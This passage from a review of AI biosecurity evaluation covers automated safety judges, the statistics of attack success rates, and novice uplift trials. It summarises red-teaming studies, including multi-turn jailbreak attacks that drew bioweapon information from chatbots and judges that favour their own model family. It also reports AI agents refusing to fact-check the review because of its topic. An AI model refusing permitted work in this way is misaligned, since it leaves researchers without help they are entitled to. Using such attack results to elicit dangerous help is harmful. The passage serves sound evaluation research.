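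*Can Large Language Models Derive New Knowledge?* (2026) used a statistical test of whether an automated judge could replace a human annotator, and its judge passed when compared with three experts. But that judge was given the correct answer and only had to compare responses with it, whereas a judge of an adversarial conversation about biology usually has to score without a reference answer.

Results for safety judges look much worse. *A Coin Flip for Safety* collected human labels for 6,642 replies from four open-weight models to requests covering many kinds of harm. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, four widely used judges were right only slightly more than half the time, which is close to chance. Accuracy also depended on the target model. On plain requests, one judge was right 45% of the time for one model and 58% for another.

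These figures seem to contradict those of Dev and colleagues, whose best autograder had an average error of only about a tenth of the scale on replies to requests from the same collection. The choice of replies probably explains much of the gap. In the coin-flip study, people labelled only replies that another automatic judge had flagged as harmful. This left out most of the plain refusals, which are easy to score. The judges tested in that study were also older, specialised classifiers, while Dev and colleagues used general models such as GPT-4.1.

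The coin-flip result means that these judges were poor at telling real successes from false alarms among the doubtful replies, which decide the attack success rate. It doesn't mean that half of all verdicts in an ordinary test are wrong, since a judge can have excellent overall accuracy simply because most replies are refusals.

The human labels in that study also recorded whether the model complied, not whether its answer was correct, so a completely wrong answer could count as harmful. Even a judge that matched those labels perfectly would not show whether an answer about biology would work.

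### Length, style and family resemblance

Judges can also give answers higher scores for being longer and more structured, rather than for their content. *SecRespond* (2026), a test of how AI agents respond to cyberattacks, cites 2023 evidence of this bias, so current judges may be less affected. The bias would be hard to spot in biology, because more specific answers are often longer. One check is to add harmless padding to a reply and see whether its score changes.

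Tone can also affect automated scores. *A Coin Flip for Safety* describes a 2025 experiment in which starting an answer with an apology shifted judges' preferences by up to 98%. A judge that treats an apology as a sign of safety would fail to flag a reply that apologises and then gives harmful help.

Favouritism towards related models is hard to measure, since a judge may prefer its own family's answers because they are better. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) controlled for this by having different judges compare the same answers, using four families of open-weight models and 9,312 pairwise comparisons. Each family's answers got between 3.4 and 8.4 percentage points more support from the judge in the same family than from the other judges. Familiarity may be part of the reason, because judges tended to favour text that was easier for them to predict.

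AI judges can favor their own answers even when the name of the model that wrote each answer is hidden. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did, and hiding the names removed only about 8% of the bias. *CAREBench* (2026) is more relevant to tests of harm. It used Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 to judge replies on child safety, and found that judges were modestly less likely to mark a reply from their own model family as unacceptable. If the same is true in biology, a developer that uses its own model as the judge will make its products look somewhat safer than they are.

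Not every study finds that judges favor models from their own family. The three judges in *SecRespond* came from three developers, and none scored its own family noticeably higher. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) also found no family preference in its data. *SecRespond* had its judges score specific checkpoints, which may reduce the bias, although *The Judge Is Not Impartial* cites earlier work in which the bias persisted even with fully objective rubrics. The bias seems real but variable, so evaluators need to measure it for their own judge and task.

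### How to validate a judge

To validate the judge, experts first score a sample of the same conversations using the same rubric, without seeing the judge's verdicts or knowing which target they are reading. The sample has to include conversations the judge did not flag, or the experts will not find the harmful answers it missed. Finding these can take many labels. In the earlier example of 1,000 conversations, about eight of the 880 unflagged conversations would be harmful, so a random sample of 100 unflagged conversations would contain only about one harmful conversation.

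Evaluators could find more harmful examples by running the same test on a version of the target without safeguards, but the judge may make different mistakes on those replies. *BenGER* (2026), a legal reasoning benchmark, gives some reason for caution because its judge passed a test of whether it could replace an expert in grading answers written by people, but failed that test for answers written by models.

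The experts also need to agree with each other. A common measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa is 1 when the judge and the experts agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more often than they would by chance. If the experts rate 95% of conversations harmless, a judge that labels every conversation harmless will agree with them 95% of the time, but its kappa will be 0.

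*Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) helpfully reports how well experts agreed with each other as well as how well the automated judge agreed with them. For its check of whether answers were valid, the kappa between judge and experts was 0.82, and the values between pairs of experts ranged from 0.82 to 0.91. The judge therefore did about as well as the least consistent pair of experts, a comparison readers could not make from the judge's kappa alone.

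Borderline replies cause much of the disagreement. In *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026), two people labelled 240 replies as safe, harmful or ambiguous. After they settled their differences, 132 replies had a clear label, and GPT-4o matched 103 of those. The sample deliberately included many replies on which automatic judges disagreed, so the proportion of ambiguous replies would be lower in an ordinary test. But a judge limited to yes or no must count every ambiguous reply as either safe or harmful, so the success rate depends on how it classifies them.

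The judge also has to be consistent. *Beyond Correctness* (2026), a paper on judges for biomedical tasks, notes that some apparent disagreements with experts come from verdicts that change between runs or from output that the software can't read. Running the judge several times on the same conversations would reveal both problems. Consistency isn't enough, though. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) describes a study in which two small judges gave highly repeatable scores that correlated only weakly with those of human raters.

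Finally, evaluators need to estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity separately for each target and publish both with confidence intervals. Fiedler also recommends reporting how much the judge's quality differs between targets. This requires some of the expert work that automation was supposed to save. If two experts each read 200 labelled conversations for each of five targets, they would do 2,000 readings in total, which would take more than 300 hours at ten minutes each. An evaluator without that much expert time can still use the judge to find conversations worth an expert's attention, but has much weaker grounds for saying that one model is safer than another.

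## When two attack success rates can be compared

Two attack success rates may not be comparable even if the judge makes no mistakes. One research team reported that its own attack on Llama 2 13B Chat, an old open-weight model, succeeded on 89% of harmful requests, while a rival method succeeded on 31%. But the team's rate came from choosing among 392 replies per request, while the rival's came from a single reply. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues at Microsoft point out that a request with a 1% chance of success per attempt has about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts. The two rates therefore don't show which method works better.

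They compare this mistake to a medical study that reports two-year survival for patients on a new treatment and three-year survival for patients on the old one. More patients are alive after two years than after three, so the new treatment could look better even if it made no difference. Recruiting more patients wouldn't help, because the study would still be comparing survival over different lengths of time.

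### What a success rate estimates

Suppose a judge counts successes on 65 of 100 goals for one target and 40 of 100 for another. As a description of the test, this is simply true. But an evaluator who concludes that the first target is less safe is making a claim about requests and conversations outside the test. Each rate then serves as an estimate of an unknown quantity, the chance that an attack of this kind succeeds. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that this quantity has no definite value until the evaluator has fixed four things:

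- **Goals:** the range of harmful requests that the result is meant to cover.
- **Conditions:** what the attacker can do, including how many attempts it gets, and how the target is set up.
- **Success criteria:** what counts as a harmful reply. The judge is only an imperfect way of applying these criteria.
- **Combining rule:** how the results of several attempts at a goal become one result.

The rule for combining repeated attempts can change the conclusion on its own. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 100 requests to two Llama 2 models, 49 times at each of 49 settings that control how varied the replies are. The success rate for a single attempt stayed near 20% at almost every setting, but the share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 attempts rose as the replies became more varied. Someone who saw only the second figure would wrongly think the settings had made the models much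 more likely to comply on each attempt.

Researchers also use the same name for different ways of calculating a success rate. Suppose an evaluator tries three approaches, and each one works on a different third of the goals. The best single approach has a success rate of 33%, but the rate is 100% if a goal counts as a success when any approach works on it. Chouldechova and colleagues found that some papers use "Top-1" for the first figure and others use it for the second.

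They set two conditions for a meaningful comparison. The first, conceptual coherence, requires that the two underlying quantities be worth comparing. The survival figures fail this condition. The second, measurement validity, requires that each rate accurately measure its intended quantity.

A test can lack validity because its requests aren't harmful, in which case a high success rate is little evidence of danger. One of the 160 requests that Chouldechova and colleagues took from an earlier study was about how paid subscriptions to adult websites work. They judged that answering the ten requests about political activities would clearly break the developer's policy in one case, possibly in seven, and not in two.

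The judge can also make a rate invalid or even reverse a ranking. In one set of cited results, a judge based on simple rules gave success rates of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When ChatGPT judged the attacks instead, the rates were 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet.

Precise criteria don't guarantee a useful measurement. An evaluator could define a harmful reply as any reply containing the word "hibiscus", and a judge could apply that definition without error, but the result would have nothing to do with safety.

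Using the same procedure on both targets doesn't guarantee a valid comparison, and it isn't always necessary. If a developer has trained its new model on the test questions, the old and new models' scores are no longer comparable, even though the test is identical. Conversely, a fair test of toxic speech in Canada would need different material in English and French, but the same definition of toxic speech. In adaptive tests, no two targets get the same messages, but the evaluator can still compare them if the goals, limits and success criteria are the same and the attacker is equally good at testing both.

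Comparisons between subjects are harder to defend. Suppose attacks on a model succeed 5% of the time in biology and 20% in cybersecurity. The model's biology safeguards may be stronger, or the biology requests may have been easier to recognise as harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to giving a novice test in one subject and a graduate test in another. The comparison would make more sense if both sets of requests reflected what real users ask, but it would then measure how often the model complies in normal use, not how well it would resist a determined attacker.

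Mismatched rates can sometimes still be compared if the direction of the mismatch is known. Suppose one target gives harmful help on 30% of goals in a single attempt, and another gives it on 10% of the same goals after 50 attempts, under the same judge. Extra attempts can't lower the rate, so the second target's single-attempt rate is at most 10%, which is still below the first target's. The comparison of 89% with 31% is different because the extra attempts favoured the method with the higher rate.

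### Messages, conversations and goals

In a multi-turn test, the evaluator also has to choose what to count. In this invented test, an attacker model pursues four goals in three conversations each, and every conversation has five turns. The table shows how many of the target's five replies were harmful:

| Goal | Conversation 1 | Conversation 2 | Conversation 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 1 |
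| B | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 1 |

These transcripts support at least four different success rates:

| What the evaluator counts | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies | 6 of 60 | 10% |
| Conversations with any harmful reply | 4 of 12 | 33% |
| Goals with any successful conversation | 3 of 4 | 75% |
| Goals with mostly successful conversations | 1 of 4 | 25% |

All four are correct. The rate per reply would help someone who runs a filter estimate how much material it has to catch. The rate per conversation is closer to what one person would get from one sitting, and the 75% figure is closer to what they would get by coming back several times.

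The choice can also decide whether two targets look different. Suppose a second target also gives six harmful replies, two in each of three conversations, all about goal A. Its rate per reply is 10%, the same as the first target's. But the share of goals with at least one successful conversation is 25% for the second target and 75% for the first. An evaluator who published only the rate per reply would hide that the first target's weakness covers three goals and the second's covers one.

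### How much could be luck?

Two rates that measure the same thing can still differ by chance. The simplest case is a test with no successes at all. If the true success rate is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent conversations is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Conversations, all unsuccessful | 95% upper bound on the success rate |
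|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 12 | 22% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

If no attack succeeds in 100 conversations, the true success rate could still be nearly 3%. *Biorisk-gym* held twelve conversations with each target, so even if a target had refused every request, the result could not have ruled out a success rate of one in five.

Comparing attack success rates against two targets takes more data than estimating the rate against one. If an attacker succeeds on 20 of 100 goals against Target A and on 12 of 100 different goals against Target B, the gap is 8 percentage points, but its 95% margin of error is about 10 points, so the targets could easily be equally safe.

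Testing both targets on the same 100 goals can help, because the evaluator can then look only at the goals where the results differed. Suppose 20 goals succeeded against A and 12 against B. If all 12 also succeeded against A, then eight goals succeeded only against A and none only against B. A split that one-sided would happen less than 1% of the time if the targets were equally safe. But if only six goals succeeded against both targets, then 14 succeeded only against A and six only against B. A split at least that uneven would happen about 12% of the time by chance. The overall success rates are 20% and 12% in both cases, so readers need the results for each goal to tell the cases apart.

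### Conversations that share a scenario

These calculations assume that the conversations are independent, and in practice many are not. An evaluator who runs ten scenarios ten times each has 100 conversations, but a target that recognises the danger in a scenario once will probably recognise it again. A standard correction estimates how many independent conversations the test is worth:

effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

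Here m is the number of conversations per scenario, and ρ measures how alike the outcomes are within a scenario, from 0 (no more alike than conversations from different scenarios) to 1 (always the same). If ρ is 0.5, the 100 conversations give as much information as about 18 independent ones, and the upper bound on the success rate after no successes rises from 3% to about 15%. If ρ is 1, they give only as much as ten, and the bound is 26%.

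Repeating a scenario gives a better estimate of how the target behaves in that scenario, but little information about scenarios the evaluator didn't write. Similarly, BioTIER runs each prompt ten times, so its 3,980 runs of dangerous requests cover only 398 different requests.

This problem affects the margins of error in Cisco's general study of 15 commercial models. Conley and Chang calculated them from the number of attacks, but the 6,986 attacks came from only 1,456 conversations. The multi-turn rate was 24.68% for GPT-5.4 and 16.20% for Claude Opus 4.6, a gap of about 8.5 points. If every attack were independent, the margin of error on that gap would be about 5 points, and the gap would be hard to attribute to chance. The margin would rise to about 11 points if attacks in the same conversation always had the same outcome, and chance could then explain the whole gap. The true margin is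 probably somewhere between, but it can't be calculated from the totals alone.

More conversations would shrink the margin of error, but only for conversations like the ones in the test. Suppose an attacker model fails in each of 10,000 independent conversations. This is very good evidence that the same attacker model, with the same instructions and similar goals, will nearly always fail against that version of the target. It is no evidence of how a virologist with another approach would do, because the test didn't include any virologists. Slater and colleagues got a very different score just by changing the attacker's background material, and nobody could have predicted that score from the margin of error on the first set of conversations. Chouldechova and colleagues are likewise more concerned with tests that measure the wrong thing than with tests that are too small.

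### Results go out of date

A comparison can also fail because the target has changed since the test. Marshall and colleagues first ran BioTIER on four leading models in May 2026 and ran it again on 2 July, with the same prompts and grading. These are the shares of dangerous prompts that each model refused:

| Model | May | 2 July | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9% | 95.0% | +0.1 |
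| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | 68.0% | −12.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.2% | 52.3% | −14.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5% | 73.5% | +28.0 |

Gemini went from well behind Grok and GPT-5.5 to ahead of both. With 398 prompts, chance can't plausibly explain changes this large. Comparing Gemini's May score with Grok's July score would have put Grok more than 20 points ahead, even though Gemini was ahead on the day Grok was tested.

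The model itself may not have changed. In May, none of Gemini's refusals came from a filter in Google's programming interface, but by July almost all of them did. A company can add, loosen or remove such a filter overnight without changing the product's name. SecureBio wrote in its summary of the work that BioTIER scores "change from one day to the next". The two published runs were weeks apart, so they don't show how quickly each change happened.

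A published rate therefore needs a date, an exact model version and a configuration, including the filters, the reasoning setting and any standing instructions. Small errors in these details matter. SecureBio's summary attributes one of the falls to GPT-5.5 Pro, but the paper attributes it to GPT-5.5, and BioTIER tested the two as separate models.

Reflection AI's open-weight model, Beam, scored 64.6% on BioTIER's dangerous prompts in the company's own run, published in November 2026. The best open-weight model in Marshall and colleagues' results scored 47.1%. Beam may well be a large improvement, since both runs used 398 prompts and a jury of three models. But the runs were months apart, and a difference in the jury or the models' settings could account for part of the gap. Beam's rank in Reflection's run, second of 13 models, is more reliable evidence because the company put all 13 through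 the same test.

In an automated conversation, the attacker and judge can change too. If both are commercial models, a new filter might make the attacker refuse more often or the judge grade more cautiously, which would change the attack success rate even if the target stayed the same. Evaluators could check for this by including an open-weight target and keeping a copy of its files. Since that target can't change, any shift in its rate larger than chance would explain must come from another part of the test.

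### Where an 88% headline came from

In July 2026, The Next Web ran the headline "No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found ..." Readers would naturally take this to mean that 88% of attempts to get help with biological weapons had succeeded.

The article opens by reporting, citing the Wall Street Journal, that Cisco researchers got information about biological weapons from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns. It then reports that the team tested 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI, with success rates from 8% to 88%.

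Those figures match Conley and Chang's study of general harms, which Cisco had published two months earlier. It covered 15 models from the same five companies, and its multi-turn rates ranged from 7.89% to 88.30%. The 88% in the headline almost certainly comes from that study, not the biological test.

The top rate was for xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning turned off, not for any of the three chatbots. Google's Gemini 3 Pro came second, and no OpenAI or Anthropic model in that study reached 25%. Conley and Chang also tested underlying models, and they caution that their results don't describe finished products with their own instructions and filters.

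A reader also cannot extract a biology figure from the general study. Its success rates ranged from 3.70% for bomb threats to 61.33% for murder, so an average over all subjects is a poor guide to any one of them. Most model-subject pairs had only five attacks. Even if five independent attacks had all failed, the true success rate could have been as high as 45%.

The Next Web gives no success rate for the biological test. "Within five turns" describes only the length of the successful conversations, which could have been one in two attempts or one in 200. The report is still worth taking seriously as what Chouldechova and colleagues call an "existence proof", because it shows that all three chatbots could be made to give some information of this kind. It can't show which of the three was the safest, or whether any was safer than the models in the general study.

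The article also mentions that experts found some of ChatGPT's answers on poisons and biological weapons "dangerously accurate". Those answers came from conversations with real users, whose accounts OpenAI then banned, so they don't show how accurate the answers in Cisco's test were.

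## From a harmful answer to real-world danger

A judge can be right that an answer meets the rubric's definition of harmful even though the answer makes a biological attack no more likely. To get from the harmful answer to real danger, an evaluator has to establish five things:

1. The answer is as accurate and specific as the judge decided.
2. It adds to what the person could have found without the model.
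3. The person could understand it and act on it.
4. The practical work would succeed.
5. The people who might attempt an attack resemble the person the attacker model played.

An adversarial conversation gives direct evidence only about the first of the five, and the judge may be wrong even about that. If each had a 50% chance of being true given the ones before it, all five would be true only about 3% of the time (0.5⁵). A 3% chance would still matter if the outcome could be a pandemic, but it is far lower than an attack success rate of, say, 60%. In *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*, Turner (2026), who has worked in and around biodefence for about 15 years, introduces a review of hundreds of papers. The review is mostly about how far biosecurity evaluations are from estimating real-world risk.

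All five also have to hold for the same person. A beginner may learn a lot from an answer but be unable to do the laboratory work, while a virologist who could do the work may already know the answer. Suppose a model raises a beginner's chance of completing a difficult project from 0.1% to 0.3%, and a specialist's from 40% to 45%. The beginner's chance triples, but the specialist's rises by 25 times as many percentage points. Which increase is more dangerous depends on how many people of each kind would try. If a thousand beginners tried for every specialist, the model would on average add 40 times as many successes among beginners as among specialists.

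### Does the answer add anything?

Much information about biological weapons is already on the open web and in scientific papers. *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models* (Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues, 2025) argues a model that accurately repeats this information is unlikely to change what anyone can do. It calls for tests that measure a model's uplift over existing sources, not just whether its answers are right.

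Ackerman and colleagues accept that a model also provides uplift if it finds or combines public information far faster than a person with a search engine could. An evaluator therefore can't rule out uplift by showing that each fact in an answer is public. A controlled study with an internet-only group would be a better check, especially if it recorded how long participants took.

Scores based on transcripts alone, such as the one in *Biorisk-gym*, leave out this comparison, so a fact from an introductory textbook could score as high as one that only a few specialists know.

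Ackerman and colleagues also object to averaging over large sets of unrelated questions. In their example, a model fails 75% of the questions on practical know-how, but its answers to the other 25% combine into fairly complete instructions for one task. Its low score would understate the danger. Conversely, if 20 questions all depend on the same skill, one improvement in the model can look like progress across the whole test.

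They also object that existing tests don't distinguish between a state laboratory and a small group of extremists, who would ask different questions and benefit from different answers. They add that the tests concentrate on biology, although an attack also involves planning and secrecy, and that access to a model might make someone more willing to attempt an attack because they would be more confident of success.

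To fix this, Ackerman and colleagues divide the broad activities an attack would involve into tasks and derive the test questions from those tasks. Evaluators can then see where a model would help an attacker most. The first version covers only bacterial threats.

An adversarial conversation avoids part of the averaging problem because the attacker model pursues one goal instead of asking unrelated questions. But it shares a weakness that Ackerman and colleagues admit in their own approach. As far as they know, no developer of these benchmarks has planned or carried out a biological attack, so developers have to reason from past cases.

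In older models, correct answers did not necessarily translate into uplift. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) notes that GPT-4 answered 60–75% of the questions in WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, while human studies of a range of models found no significant advantage over the internet alone. Models have improved greatly since then, so the gap between test scores and uplift could be quite different today.

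### Novices with AI and novices without it

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) compared AI with the internet in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. Researchers from Scale AI, a data and evaluation company, ran the study with SecureBio and two universities. They recruited two groups of people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments.

The first group was ten people from fields such as English and philosophy, who answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months. They alternated between tasks with access to several AI models and tasks with only the internet. The second group was 47 people with scientific or technical backgrounds who could program. Most did one long task, either with AI or without it. There were ten tasks in all, from eight sets of tests, and the longest took up to 13 hours.

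| Test | Internet only | With AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% |
| One of the coding tasks | 16.7% | 77.8% |
| Long-Form Virology | 58.2% | 53.4% |

Overall, AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, a factor of about three and a half. Zhang and colleagues describe the novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate, but this figure is an odds ratio, which compares the two groups' ratios of right answers to wrong ones. At 5% accuracy there is one right answer for every 19 wrong ones, and at 17% there is about one for every five.

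AI helped on all of the eight sets except Long-Form Virology. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the models had little to add there because all the participants had been given the key scientific paper for that test. If so, it shows how uplift depends on what people already have. The result is less reliable than the others, though, because the researchers accidentally left out part of the participants' instructions.

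Novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. The experts worked without AI and had 15 to 30 minutes per question, so this is partly a comparison between people with different tools.

Models often scored higher alone than novices did with their help. On a test of molecular biology methods, novices with AI scored 25.3%, while models alone scored 49.2%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the participants weren't getting the best out of the models. But the result also shows a limit of written tests, since participants could have matched the model's score by copying its answers. A written uplift study therefore partly measures the model's knowledge again, and gives weaker evidence about whether the person understood the answer.

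On Humanity's Last Exam, a general test of very hard questions, novices with AI scored 27.8% and the best model alone scored 21.1%. The novices may have contributed something, but a few participants had found questions from the test online, and the researchers stopped collecting data on it early.

The study's conclusion about safeguards seems too strong. Zhang and colleagues report that 89.6% of participants with AI gave no indication of difficulty in getting past safeguards, which Scale AI's summary describes as nearly 90% "indicating no meaningful barriers". But participants may have had difficulty without mentioning it. They were also answering benchmark questions, and at least one of the tests, the Virology Capabilities Test, leaves out overtly hazardous material. Only 11% of participants used Claude Opus 4, the model for which Anthropic first turned on its stronger protections.

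Smaller written trials can support only even weaker conclusions. Reflection AI had 20 people write plans for a harmful biological project to see whether its model Beam gave novices more help than Kimi K3, another open-weight model. The difference was not statistically significant, and the company concluded that neither model offers novices material uplift. But comparing two models can't by itself show whether either is better than a search engine, and 20 people are too few to rule out a substantial effect.

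### Novices in a laboratory

A person cannot acquire laboratory skills just by copying a model's answers. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes skill, rather than knowledge, as often the main barrier for an untrained person. The participants in this pilot study were employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never done this kind of laboratory work.

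*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger trial at Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts. The researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The participants worked independently in a fully equipped laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Three of their five tasks modelled the core of the process for making a virus from its genetic sequence.

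The researchers gave participants a goal for each task but no instructions for reaching it. Their only training was a safety course and a four-hour introduction to using AI. The staff who assessed the results didn't know which participants had used AI. The models ran without safety classifiers, so these filters can't explain the outcome.

| Outcome | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
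| What the researchers had assumed beforehand | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| What experts and skilled forecasters had predicted | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Succeeded at growing cells, one of the core tasks | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* notes that many experts had predicted a larger effect. But only nine people completed the core tasks, so the estimate is very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two completion rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which includes both a large reduction and a large increase. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of completion, their trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it.

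Some other results favoured AI. Participants with AI were more likely to reach 21 of the 22 intermediate steps, and they successfully grew cells about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the trial because so few people had finished. That makes it weaker evidence than the comparison they had planned. For novices using mid-2025 models on tasks like these, a very large effect looks unlikely, but a modest benefit is quite plausible.

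### Why the two results differ

*From Protocol to Pipette* (2026) describes these two studies as the most rigorous attempts yet to assess AI's biological risks empirically. Their results seem to conflict, since AI more than tripled accuracy in one and made no clear difference to completion in the other.

Part of the explanation may be arithmetic. Suppose a project has two planning steps, each with an 80% chance of success, and one practical step with a 10% chance. The chance of completing all three is 6.4%. A model that made the planning perfect would raise this only to 10%. In a group of 77 people, successes would rise from about five to about eight, a difference that a trial could easily miss.

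*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) describes a similar gap in published evaluations. Uplift is now large at the idea stage, where test scores are close to the maximum, but low and uneven across the whole process.

The models also gave bad advice. On one of the harder tasks in the laboratory trial, they often recommended the wrong materials. Participants with AI first requested materials sooner than the others, but were no more likely to request the right ones. SecureBio and RAND analyzed the participants' transcripts and found that the models were frequently wrong (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*). This suggests that a lack of hands-on skill wasn't the only barrier. A trained biologist might have noticed the mistakes.

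The same analysis found that models from 2026 gave more accurate advice, so the 2025 trial may well understate how much current models would help. The analysis can't show by how much, because better advice removes only one of the obstacles the novices faced.

Many participants also used the models only to a limited extent. Among those with AI, 40% never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped a model identify a problem. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because people can learn things by watching a task that they can't learn from text. But participants who used AI more were no more successful at growing cells, so heavier use alone might not have changed the result.

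Researchers also disagree about how much protection a lack of laboratory experience provides. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that biosecurity professionals risk relying too much on this inexperience, because the simplest kind of misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. The trial gives this view some support. More than half of the novices who had only the internet learned to grow cells, which Hong and colleagues had expected to be hard without a teacher. But only about one in 17 participants completed all three core tasks.

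The trial may overstate or understate what someone could do outside it. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and the materials, which a person acting in secret would have to obtain, and simplified some of the tasks. But participants worked four hours a day for eight weeks and weren't allowed to study the tasks at home or ask anyone for help. A determined person could spend much longer and might not work alone.

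### Novices and working scientists

Evaluators have good reasons to worry about novices. Ackerman and colleagues argue that people with little skill are more likely than capable groups to attempt a biological attack, have more to gain from a model's help, and could still do substantial harm. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports a survey of more than 100 national security experts, who also saw AI's chief threat as lowering the barrier for less-skilled actors and states. Seventy per cent believed that AI already meaningfully increases the risk of someone developing a biological weapon, or will within two to three years. However, the survey measures opinion, and forecasters of the laboratory trial's results expected AI to more than double the completion rate.

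Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) includes five cases in which working scientists used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. Anthropic doesn't assert that any of them intended harm.

Evaluators give the attacker model a harmful goal, but a real scientist may contribute to something dangerous without having one. Anthropic gives the example of the Soviet Union's biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers, most of whom thought they were doing basic or defensive work. A test in which the attacker model plays a malicious novice would be a poor imitation of a conversation with one of these researchers.

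Safeguards designed for novices can also miss scientists. Anthropic concluded that its classifiers had worked well in the areas they were meant to cover. In one of the five cases, the classifiers restricted a researcher to Anthropic's weakest models, which the company estimated gave limited, mainly clerical help. In two others, the work went ahead largely unimpeded because the classifiers are designed to keep novices away from known weapons, and the research was on something else. A product could therefore do very well in tests with simulated novices and still give useful help to a scientist whose work is dangerous.

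Turner, by contrast, asked a group of AI agents to check the facts in his review, and nearly every model he tried refused because of the subject, so he checked it himself. Anthropic concluded from its five cases that access to the most sensitive help should depend partly on who the user is, and that conclusion would also apply here.

The five cases can't show what share of dangerous users are scientists, because Anthropic could report only people it had detected and chose these cases as illustrations. When it reviewed 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Anthropic treats the five cases as evidence that scientists linked to such states want to use its models for research with dangerous applications, but not as evidence that Claude has brought a biological attack closer.

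For a scientist, the practical work is less of an obstacle, and the main uncertainty is whether the model adds anything. The trials with novices can't settle this. METR (2026), an evaluation group that helped run the laboratory trial, wants researchers to start piloting studies of experts. It expects these studies to be substantially more difficult, because experts are harder to recruit and success is harder to define in original research than in a standard procedure.

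### What one success or failure can show

Both successful and failed attacks can be evidence of whether a model is dangerous, but a success doesn't prove uplift and a failure doesn't prove safety. How much an evaluator can learn from either result depends on how often that result would occur with a dangerous model and with a harmless one.

Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 20% chance that a model would give dangerous uplift. In the weaker of two invented tests, the judge reports a success against 60% of dangerous models, because the attacker misses some of them, and against 40% of models that aren't dangerous, because the rubric counts public information as harmful. In the better test, these figures are 90% and 10%. The table shows the chance that the model is dangerous after each result:

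| Test | After a success | After a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker test | 27% | 14% |
| Better test | 69% | 3% |

The weaker test should not change the evaluator's mind much, whether the attack succeeds or fails. The evaluator could learn more from failures by using a more capable attacker, and more from successes by comparing the answers with what a search engine provides.

If experts confirm that even one answer breaks the developer's own rules, that shows the safeguards can fail, whether or not the answer would help anyone cause harm.

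### Deciding before the trials finish

METR argues that it is impractical for developers to wait for studies with people before releasing a model, even if only those studies can test whether someone could use an answer. A rigorous trial can take many weeks, while a company typically has between a few days and a few weeks from the end of training to its planned release. Four new frontier models came out during the laboratory trial, and participants got access to one of them, Claude Opus 4.1, only four days before the trial ended. Hong and colleagues published their results six months later.

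Finding people who can run such a trial is harder than paying for it. The trial took four people more than a year of dedicated work. METR puts its cost at $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, another set of biology questions.

METR proposes running large trials about every six months and using them to check the faster tests that developers run on each model in between. These trials could also make adversarial conversations more useful. Evaluators currently have very little basis for using a model's harmful answers in conversations to predict how much it would help novices in the laboratory. They would have more if the trials showed that models that gave more harmful answers also gave novices more help.

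Faster tests also need replacing as models improve. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* that many benchmark tasks no longer provide useful information about new models. Models' recent gains are concentrated in difficult tasks that researchers think are relevant to real-world risk, but only studies with people could confirm their relevance.

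METR also argues that developers should build safeguards before a trial shows that they are needed, because good filters take months to develop. Anthropic has gone further and deployed stronger safeguards before the evidence was settled, as it did with Claude Opus 4. It was concerned then that the model might help people who had basic training, but it can no longer rule out that its current models would meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research.

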